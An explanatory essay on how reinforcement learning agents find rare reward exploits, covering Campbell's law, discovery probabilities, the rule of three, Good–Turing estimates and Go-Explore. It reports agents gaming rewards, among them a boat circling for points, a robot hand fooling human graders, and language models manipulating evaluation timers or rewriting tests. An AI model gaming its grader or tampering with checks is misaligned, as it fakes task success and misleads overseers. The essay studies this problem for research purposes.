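# How massive trial and error with environment resets finds rare reward exploits

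## Campbell's law, reward and exploits

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes slightly so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models all learn this way. The reward is almost always a stand-in for something harder to measure, and agents often learn to raise the reward without producing what it stands for. Because a computer can restart the task after every attempt and run it millions of times, the agent can find loopholes that a person would be very unlikely to find. People under pressure to improve a number behave similarly, and the best-known statement of this tendency, Campbell's law, dates from the 1970s.

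The standard example from machine learning is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a game whose aim most people take to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and Clark and Amodei assumed that a boat that raced well would score well. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

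### The two claims in Campbell's law

In a 1976 paper on measuring the effects of social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more officials use a statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely the statistic is to "distort and corrupt" whatever it was supposed to measure. Campbell counted these as two laws, but "Campbell's law" now covers both.

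One of Campbell's own examples shows the difference between corrupting an indicator and distorting the process it measures. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the case. This corrupts the indicator, though the policing itself may go on much as before. But the same pressure also affected plea bargaining, and so changed the sentences that courts handed out. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed.

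Campbell treated the effect as a matter of degree, a strong tendency with exceptions. In Chicago, jobs, money and power depended on the vote count, and people distrusted it despite elaborate safeguards. People widely trusted the census, which had few safeguards and, until shortly before he wrote, little political use. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal and named some indicators, including the census and the cost-of-living index, that seemed relatively immune to distortion.

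Campbell's closest case to reinforcement learning comes from Texarkana, where private contractors taught schoolchildren and were paid according to each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most people found this defence scandalous, but it would accurately describe the training set-up of an RL agent.

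*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) describes the process behind Campbell's law as closely related to reward hacking, the usual machine-learning name for what the boat did. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, list the boat alongside universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. Machine-learning papers more often cite Goodhart's law, commonly put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Some use the name more narrowly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it covers only cases where training on the measure at first improves the real result and then, past some point, makes it worse.

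Both of Campbell's claims fit the boat, since its score was no longer evidence of good racing and it had stopped racing. His phrase about how much people use the indicator fits less well, because the degree of use hardly varies in RL. The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, and the designers' unstated wishes have no influence unless somebody builds them in.

### Policy, episode, reset, reward

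An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in the current situation. An episode is one complete attempt at the task; people who train language models usually call it a rollout. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward per episode. Because the policy assigns probabilities, two episodes under the same policy can go quite differently, and this variation can produce behaviour that nobody planned.

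After each episode, a reset returns the environment to an earlier state. Dharna and colleagues describe a common setup for simulated walking robots, in which the trial ends and the robot returns to its starting position if its torso drops below a certain height. For a language model that writes software, a reset can mean a fresh copy of all the files. The reset undoes any damage from the last attempt, and only what the agent has learned carries over.

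The proxy reward is the score that the training process computes, and the true reward is the result that the designers wanted. Designers usually have a reason for accepting a gap between the two, as NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that rewarding only a win gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which goes up for smaller achievements such as killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, according to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

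With language models, the proxy reward comes from a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each attempt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes graders by the source of their judgements. For conversation, the grader is often a model that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or an AI judge. For mathematics and code, it is often a checker such as a set of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code and compare its output with the correct output. Even checkers, which look more trustworthy because they test facts, assess only the end product, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a guess with invented reasoning can get the same mark as a careful derivation.

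### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward but low true reward because of a flaw in the environment, the game or the grader. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same thing as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

The reward for a bad behaviour can be high in two senses. In the first, the bad behaviour outscores the best honest behaviour, so an agent that maximises the score perfectly will end up with the bad one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a mathematical treatment of imperfect rewards, treats this as the classic reward error. It also covers a weaker case, in which the bad output scores less than the truly best output but more than the policy's current average. Such an output can still do harm, because training can stall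 near it for a while.

Whether true reward is "low" depends entirely on what the designers intended, and nothing in the training computation marks it as low. During training, an exploit and a good but unexpected solution are both unusual behaviour that scored well. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played an unconventional move against the champion Lee Sedol that turned out to be excellent. Krakovna and colleagues put that move on the same spectrum as a robot arm's trick for collecting reward without stacking any blocks, and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

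Skalse and colleagues formalize this by calling a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, such that B scores better than A on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

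That second proxy is unusual. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a reversal exists for every pair of rewards, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This falls well short of proving that corruption is inevitable, because a reversal can be far smaller than anything one would call an exploit. The definition also requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and assumes nothing about the route that training takes, so it leaves open whether an agent would ever reach such a pair.

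### Where the flaw can lie

The flaw behind an exploit can be in the scoring rule, the physics or game code, or the grader, and each needs a different kind of repair.

The robot arm just mentioned had a faulty scoring rule. It was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. The simulated physics and the measurement were both correct, but the designers had chosen the wrong quantity to reward. The scoring rule was also at fault in CoastRunners.

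The physics or game code can also be wrong, even when the goal is sensible. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace such cases to false assumptions about the simulator, often ones that had never occurred to the designer.

Some exploits work because the grader misjudges what it sees. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Graders of code can also be exploited. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible test cases, and tampering with the system that runs the test. It cites reports by the evaluation group METR of leading models that used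 cached answers or manipulated an evaluation timer.

These categories overlap. In one set of experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by repairing the boundary code. If the researchers had instead penalised leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. Another distinction is unclear for language models, because the tests that grade their code may be in files that the model can edit. Wang and colleagues therefore class the rewriting of tests with exploits of the environment.

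Reward hacking is not confined to old games. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own documentation for recent leading models still records it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent. These figures describe finished models, so a model with a low rate may still have found many exploits that its developers dealt with during training.

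### An easy loophole

The boat has become the standard example of reward exploits. Almost nine years later, Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, saw no difference between it and a language model whose reward only roughly tracks helpfulness. That comparison seems right about proxies, but the boat is a poor example of a rare exploit because the lagoon was probably easy to find. This is an inference from the layout of the game, since OpenAI didn't report how many episodes the agent needed. Every target gives points as soon as the boat hits it, so even a clumsy circle earns something, and a slightly better-timed one earns more. The agent could improve in small steps, each of them rewarded, without needing an improbable run of actions to get started. A person who cared only about points might well have spotted the lagoon in an afternoon. Human players missed those points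 mainly because nearly all of them were trying to finish the race.

Here, an exploit is rare if a single episode under the agent's current policy has only a small chance of containing it. It might take a precise sequence of moves that earns nothing until the last one, or an input that no ordinary user would type. A person gaming an indicator gets few tries at finding something like that, because each one takes time and a failure can lose them money, their reputation or their job. An RL agent can get millions of tries, and the environment resets after every failure, with no lasting consequence. Campbell described gaming as a tendency that grows stronger as more depends on the indicator. Does searching this much, with such harmless failures, make gaming nearly certain wherever an exploit exists?

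## How rare an exploit is and how many episodes it takes to find

Whether an agent finds an exploit depends on p, the chance that a single episode contains it, and on how many episodes the agent gets. The value of p depends on the exploit, the policy, and the tasks in the training set. If only one task in a thousand has the flaw, p is a thousandth of what it would be if every task had it.

### What makes p small

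An exploit can be rare even if it takes no skill. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. Before training, "whisper" appeared in 84 percent of the stories and "Tuesday" in 0.16 percent. The model was able to write either word, so "Tuesday" was the rarer exploit only because the model hardly ever used it when given this prompt.

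An exploit that people already know about can still have a low p, the chance that a single episode finds it. Some AI judges will accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) searched 174,760 responses from a small model for 14 families of such answers, all previously published and easy to type. It found 19 examples, about one in 9,200, so p for all 14 families together was only about 10⁻⁴. By contrast, the boat that learned to circle a lagoon collecting points in the racing game CoastRunners surprised the people who trained it, though the p of that exploit was probably high.

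An exploit that needs a long, exact sequence of actions is hard to find by chance because the probabilities multiply. If an agent must make 20 correct choices and picks randomly between two options each time, the probability p of finding the exploit in one attempt is about one in a million. With four options, it is about one in a trillion. Restoring the environment to a point partway through the sequence raises p because the agent has fewer choices left to guess. Prior learning also raises p. If the agent has already learned 19 of the 20 actions for a legitimate purpose, it has to guess only the remaining one, so with two options p is one half.

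A policy discovers an exploit only when it produces the exploit and the grader rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the policy's rate of producing a pattern by the judge's rate of accepting it. One of their judges accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, while the model its developers built it from accepted "{" on 13 percent. The same policy would earn its first reward for "{" almost five times as fast with the first judge. When a grader accepts an exploit only some of the time, p in the formulas below should be this product.

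### The chance of at least one discovery

Suppose for now that p stays constant and that episodes are independent. One episode lacks the exploit with probability 1 − p, and n episodes all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, the chance of missing the exploit in all n episodes, (1 − p)ⁿ, is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of occurrences. At np = 1, the chance of finding the exploit is 63 percent, so a one-in-a-million exploit has a 37 percent chance of not turning up in a million episodes. For a 95 percent chance of finding an exploit, e⁻ⁿᵖ must fall to 0.05, which happens when np is just under 3. That takes about 3/p episodes.

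| p | 1,000 episodes | 50,000 episodes | 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 39% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 4.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 1.0% |

The middle column corresponds roughly to one experimental RL run on a small language model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs on coding problems with more than 19.3 million rollouts, or about 59,000 per run. A run of that length has about a 6 percent chance of finding an exploit with a constant p of 10⁻⁶, but at least one of the 325 runs would almost certainly find it. A laboratory that trains many models on the same environment can therefore expect to encounter exploits that most of its runs miss.

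The table also helps in judging Prime Intellect's claim that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits. The evidence is an experiment in which the word "Tuesday" rose from about 0.16 percent of stories to 48 percent within 100 training steps. At 128 stories per step, that starting rate gives a 95 percent chance of discovery within the first 15 steps, so this was an easy search. The starting rate is uncertain, because all six reported word rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and saw "Tuesday" in one of them. The experiment is good evidence about exploits with a p of around one in a thousand, but weak evidence about one with a p of 10⁻⁹, which would need three billion episodes for the same 95 percent chance, even if p never fell.

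Environments often have more than one flaw. If an environment has ten exploits, with p = 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on down to 10⁻¹², an agent will almost surely find the first four in ten million episodes. It has a 63 percent chance of finding the fifth, a 10 percent chance of finding the sixth and a 1 percent chance of finding the seventh. The chance of finding at least one of the last three is about one in a thousand. On average, the agent finds 4.7 of the ten. Running ten times as many episodes raises the average by only about one, to 5.7.

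Software testers have measured something very similar. A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by running it on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the times in their data, which ignores the work of coordinating them. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but each additional bug took exponentially more machines. Their model adds up 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the bugs, as the ten-exploit example does. Each new discovery multiplies the effort by a steady factor when the probabilities are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, as I assumed above with the powers of ten. Real programs can be less regular.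 In libxml2, for example, coverage of the code jumped unexpectedly late in the search.

The chance that the agent finds any exploit at all depends mostly on the most common one. In the ten-exploit example, the exploit with p = 10⁻³ alone makes a discovery virtually certain within 10,000 episodes. Once the designers fix it, the next takes ten times as many episodes to find. The chances of many rare exploits can also add up. If a thousand different exploits each have p = 10⁻⁸ and never occur together, each episode has a one-in-100,000 chance of containing one of them.

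### When p changes during training

So far p has been constant, but the purpose of training is to change the policy, and p changes with it. Let pₜ be the chance that episode t contains the exploit, given that no earlier episode did. The chance that the agent never finds it is then the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For small probabilities, this product is close to e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of the pₜ. If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero, and an agent that trains forever is certain to find the exploit. If the sum is finite and no single pₜ equals 1, the product stays above zero, and the agent may never find the exploit however long it trains.

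If p starts at 10⁻⁵ and falls smoothly, halving every 10,000 episodes, its sum over all episodes is 10⁻⁵ × 10,000 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.144. The chance of ever finding the exploit is then 1 − e⁻⁰·¹⁴⁴, or about 13 percent. Nearly all of that chance falls within the first 50,000 episodes, and another billion episodes would add almost nothing. If p stayed at 10⁻⁵, one million episodes would almost guarantee a discovery.

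With a slower decline, discovery can be certain in theory but still unlikely in practice. Suppose p again starts at 10⁻⁵ and halves over the first 10,000 episodes, but then takes 20,000 more to halve again, 40,000 more after that, and so on. The sum of p over all episodes has no limit, so the agent is bound to find the exploit eventually, but reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 10¹⁷ episodes.

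An exploit's p can shrink like this because the agent has settled on something else. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) analysed a very simple setting, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with a fixed positive reward, and learns only from the actions it picks. Under some learning rules, repeatedly picking one mediocre action makes every other action exponentially less likely. The chances of trying something else then have a finite sum, and Mei and colleagues prove that the agent may never again pick the action with the highest reward, which could be an exploit.

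The result depends on the learning rule. With the standard method, softmax policy gradient, the chance of trying something else falls only in proportion to 1/t while the agent repeats a mediocre action. These chances add up to infinity over time, so the agent cannot repeat the action forever, though it may do so for a very long time. Natural policy gradient can lock in permanently. Mei and colleagues describe it as the prototype for popular algorithms such as PPO, which makes it closer to what practitioners use. Their proofs assume that rewards are noise-free and that the agent learns only from its own current policy. Mei and colleagues do not estimate how often real training runs lock in.

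Two simple ways around the problem make exploits easier to find. The first is to train again from the beginning with different random numbers. If each run has a 13 percent chance of finding the exploit, as in the halving example, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 21 independent runs will find it. The second is to keep the agent trying actions it no longer favours. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends choosing actions with a separate policy that gives each action a sufficiently high probability. If this keeps an exploit's p from ever falling below 10⁻⁸, the agent is certain to find the exploit eventually and has a 95 percent chance of finding it within 300 million episodes.

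p can also rise before the exploit has ever occurred, because practice at one task changes behaviour on others. A coding agent that learns to inspect the files around it for legitimate reasons is more likely to come across the expected answers. The initial p is therefore an unreliable guide to how many episodes discovery will take. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took longer to reach hacks in half of its rollouts, although that time also depends on how fast an exploit spreads after it is discovered.

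### What a clean record shows

When no one has seen an exploit in n episodes, the discovery formula also gives an upper limit on p. If p were 3/n, the chance of seeing no exploit in n episodes would be only 5 percent. Statisticians therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n, which they call the rule of three. For 50,000 episodes without an exploit, the limit is 6 × 10⁻⁵.

An exploit right at that limit would have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the next 50,000 episodes, so a clean pilot as long as the planned training run rules out very little. To be confident that the run has less than a 5 percent chance of finding the exploit, the designers would need a clean pilot about 60 times as long as the run itself. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty after release, when a model is used so much that behaviour nobody saw during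 development is likely to become prominent.

Because the policy changes during training, a clean training record limits only the average of p over all the policies used. A million clean episodes put that average below 3 × 10⁻⁶. But the current policy may differ considerably from the early ones, and if only the last 10,000 episodes resemble it, the limit for the current p is 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. The record also covers only exploits that somebody would have recognised. A monitor that looks for edited test files will record a run as clean even if the agent reads the answers from memory.

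### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three works only for a specific event. Another method estimates the combined probability of all the kinds of behaviour that have not yet occurred, without knowing what they are. Alan Turing devised it with I. J. Good while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and ecologists later used it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, treating each random input as a captured animal and each path through the program as a species.

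The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is f₁/n, where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If any one of the n observations had come last, it would have been new only if its kind appears exactly once in the sample. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so f₁/n is a good guess at the chance that the next one will be new.

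Böhme's example is a fuzzer running on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had dropped to 8 × 10⁻⁷. The fuzzer had found no crashes. Since a crash would count as a new path, the chance that the next input would crash the program was no higher than the chance that it would take a new path.

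For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a tighter limit after 24 hours, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, because the fuzzer could detect crashes. Good–Turing is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Someone could sample many attempts from a frozen policy, sort them by what the agent did, and count the kinds that occurred only once. An exploit that hadn't yet appeared would belong to one of the unseen kinds, if the sorting was fine enough to separate it from legitimate behaviour.

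The policy would have to be frozen because the estimate assumes fixed probabilities. Many fuzzers break this assumption, since they keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them. In 2018 Böhme expected the resulting error to shrink as testing went on. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimators put the remaining risk far too low for such fuzzers, because the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the search adapts. An engineer who trusted the estimate might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety it implied. An RL agent also builds on its successes, so the same warning should apply to estimates that pool episodes from across a training run.

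The estimate can also be too high, because one input often reaches many new pieces of code together. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the first input covers 23 pieces of code, each seen once, so the formula gives a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain a piece of code seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves, and this cut the typical error to a fifth. Agents would require the same care, since a single odd episode can contain several unfamiliar actions.

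### Trying to measure very small rates

All of these methods sample directly from the policy, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call highly inefficient for rare failures. They instead pause the model partway through its answers and draw more samples from the partial answers that look likely to end in the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a small set is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce it.

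A third method, importance sampling, produces the rare event more often than it would normally occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model opens its reasoning in a certain way once in a million attempts, and this opening leads to an exploit half the time. A researcher can use a second model that produces the opening once in ten attempts, let the first model continue from there, and weight each resulting exploit by 1/100,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. On average, this gives the correct exploit rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per attempt, after far fewer attempts than direct sampling would need.

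In 2026 the research group EleutherAI tested whether this could reveal reward hacking before it became visible. It generated 1,200 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a checker with one deliberate flaw and a second, secure checker. A solution that passed only the flawed checker counted as an exploit. One flawed checker, for example, skipped all its tests if the code contained a certain phrase. The prompts included hints with enough information for the model to use the flaw, so the measured rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems.

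The model, GPT-OSS-20B, learned to exploit the checkers through supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, rather than finding them by trial and error as an RL agent would. The researchers chose this method partly because it was cheaper and more predictable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes their earlier difficulty in getting models to hack through RL. The study therefore tests ways to measure p, but it does not show how quickly RL finds an exploit.

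The researchers saved copies of the model during training and measured each copy's exploit rate by letting it attempt the problems many times. The first copy had a rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. This figure is rough, since they mention only two successful exploits in about 10,000 attempts, which would fit any true rate from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁴. Four types of exploit did not appear at all in the first three copies. The last copy used these four in 44 percent of its attempts, so their early absence did not predict what further training would produce.

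For the importance sampling, EleutherAI trained a second copy of the model to write exploits and used the openings of its reasoning. The estimate for the first copy was 3 × 10⁻⁹, about 100,000 times lower than the actual rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Across the early copies, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Errors that large would seriously mislead anyone planning a run. At a constant p of 3 × 10⁻⁹, a run of 50,000 episodes has a 0.015 percent chance of finding an exploit, while at 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ it is practically certain to find one. The estimates came within a factor of six only when the model was exploiting about 7 percent of its attempts, which is often enough to count the exploits directly.

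The method failed because the researchers had assumed that a model would reason about an exploit before using it. The second model's reasoning usually showed an intention to cheat, but most exploits early in training did not happen that way. The researchers searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". In an early copy, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 successes contained no such word and seemed to be an honest attempt that happened to produce exploiting code. In a later copy, only 32 of 192 lacked such words. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking "accidental" and the later ones as looking deliberate.

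After the first few copies, the upward trend in the estimates correctly separated the exploit types that would later pass 10 percent from those that would not. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that did not pass 10 percent came from models that had never trained on exploits. This made the task much easier than predicting the course of a single RL run.

Accidental exploits matter most for RL. A grader that checks only the final code gives an accidental exploit the same reward as a planned one, so both count towards p. An estimate of p based on how a model would cheat on purpose leaves out accidental exploits, which made up most of the early cases in this experiment.

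## What resetting the environment adds

The discovery formula assumes that a failed episode has no effect on the next one. Resets make this true in a simulator, but a physical robot that drops and breaks a glass can't use it in the next attempt.

Suppose that, without resets, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of finding an exploit and a one-in-a-thousand chance (q) of ending the search for good, by breaking the equipment or getting an account closed. The chance of ever finding the exploit is then p/(p + q), or about 0.1 percent. Allowing a billion attempts would not help, because the search nearly always ends within the first few thousand. If a reset undoes each of these failures, three million attempts give a 95 percent chance of finding the exploit.

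Parallel copies can partly replace resets. A thousand robots that nobody repairs would have a 63 percent chance of finding the exploit between them, but nearly all of them would end up broken. A simulator provides the same thousand fresh starts at almost no cost.

Resets also make attempts comparable. According to *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), the standard method for training language-model agents has the model attempt each task several times from the same initial state, then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Because the starting state is the same, an above-average score cannot come from an easier start. If one attempt finds an exploit while the others try the task legitimately and fail, its reward is clearly much higher than theirs.

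Finally, a reset erases whatever the environment has recorded about the agent. A simulated customer is as trusting after 10,000 attempts to cheat him as before the first, and a simulated login page keeps no count of wrong passwords from earlier attempts. The reset doesn't affect the engineers running the training, though, and they can notice an exploit and repair the flaw if they read the logs.

### Restarting and restoring

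An ordinary reset returns the agent to the start of the task. Many simulators can also save their complete state at any moment and restore it later. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this local simulator access, meaning that the agent may begin an episode from any state it has already encountered. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the word "local" to a 2021 paper but notes that many older algorithms already worked this way.

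Theorists also study less restricted kinds of access. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers one called a generative model, in which the learner can specify any state and action and receive the reward and the next state. Local access seems closer to the search for unknown exploits, because an agent can seldom describe a strange game state before reaching it.

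### A lock with a trillion combinations

A hypothetical lock has four buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. A wrong press ends the attempt, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. Pressing buttons at random from the start opens it about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts.

If the agent can save the lock's state after each correct press and restore it after a mistake, it has to guess only one button at a time. Each button takes four guesses on average, so the agent opens the lock after about 80. In more than 95 percent of cases, 110 guesses are enough. The average is now 20 fours added together instead of multiplied together. A lock twice as long would take 160 guesses on average, compared with more than 10²⁴ attempts if each one had to begin from the start.

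| How the agent searches | Attempts, on average | Button presses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random presses from the start | 1.1 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Random presses, with one saved state at the halfway point | 2.1 million | 2.8 million |
| From the start, repeating the correct presses found so far | 80 | 840 |
| From the furthest state reached | 80 | 80 |

The agent in the third row uses only ordinary resets. It starts again each time, repeats the presses already found to be correct, and then guesses the next one. It needs about ten times as many presses as an agent that restores states, which is still tiny compared with a trillion. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from remembering how to return to the furthest point and from not experimenting on the way there.

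But repeating the presses works only if they always have the same effect. If each press had a 25 percent chance of misfiring, the agent would get through 19 remembered presses only 0.4 percent of the time. Restoring a saved state would put the agent directly in front of the last button.

Both methods also depend on recognising progress before the lock opens. Suppose a wrong press no longer ends the attempt. If the lock looks the same whatever the agent does, no state looks worth saving, and the agent must again guess all 20 presses together. If the lock instead displays a different meaningless number after every sequence, each state looks new, and the agent has to keep four states after one press, 16 after two, and over a trillion after 20.

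Exploits differ in how visible partial progress is. An agent climbing out of a game's map passes through places unlike any it has seen. An exploit that relies on a hidden counter overflowing after 65,536 jumps may show no sign of progress until the last jump, in which case saved states are little help.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) turned this way of searching into an algorithm in *Go-Explore* and tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. The best earlier agents averaged around 11,500 points.

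The algorithm keeps an archive of states, which at first contains only the opening of the game. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, usually favouring those that the search has visited less often.
2. Return to that state by restoring the saved copy, without any experimenting on the way.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, each with a 95 percent chance of repeating the one before.
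4. Save every new kind of state, along with its score and the actions that led to it. If the search has reached a familiar kind of state with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

The program decides what counts as new by shrinking the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treating identical images as the same kind of state. This phase involves no neural network or learning.

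Ordinary agents explore by mixing random actions into the whole episode. An agent that acts randomly 1 percent of the time will complete a 300-action route without a random action in only about 5 percent of episodes. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem derailment. They also describe detachment, in which an agent finds a promising area, leaves it for another and forgets how to get back.

Go-Explore solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, each lasting 1.2 billion game frames. Each solution was a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game varies slightly. A second phase therefore trained an agent with a method from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). Each episode starts from a saved state in a successful run, at first close to the end. In OpenAI's post of the same title, the agent begins one jump away from a key, and the starting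 point moves back as the agent improves. After this training, the Go-Explore agents averaged 43,763 points with random disturbances in the game. When the researchers replaced the shrunken screen with hand-coded information about the level, room, position and keys, the average rose to 666,474.

Go-Explore used a bug in the game. The first level ends in a treasure room, which the player normally must leave after a short time. A particular sequence of actions, known to a few enthusiasts as the "treasure room curse", lets the player stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the level, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug. The researchers removed these routes before the second phase, so the 43,763 points do not depend on the bug.

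These figures suggest that the exploit was rare because the treasure room was hard to reach, a problem that saved states help with. The other 43 runs never solved the first level, but the runs that did usually used the bug in their best route. The hand-coded version favored states on the highest level reached so far. Its runs spent less time on the bug, and their best routes came from solving more levels.

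According to the notes to its code, *atari reset*, the earlier agent from Salimans and Chen's project also learned to exploit a flaw in the emulator that made a key reappear, and it scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the human demonstration that supplied its starting states.

### How much of the gain comes from restoring

Go-Explore could have replayed its recorded actions from the start instead of restoring states, because the Atari games behave identically every time. Runs that solved the first level took an average of 640 million frames to do so, and Ecoffet and colleagues calculated that with replay they would have taken 33 billion, about 50 times as many. In the hand-coded version, the ratio grew from about 26 for the first level to about 260 for the eleventh, because the routes to replay kept getting longer.

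In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) also built a version that learns a policy for returning to earlier places instead of restoring states in the middle of the game. With hand-coded information, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far more than agents without an archive. The version that restored states reached 1.7 million.

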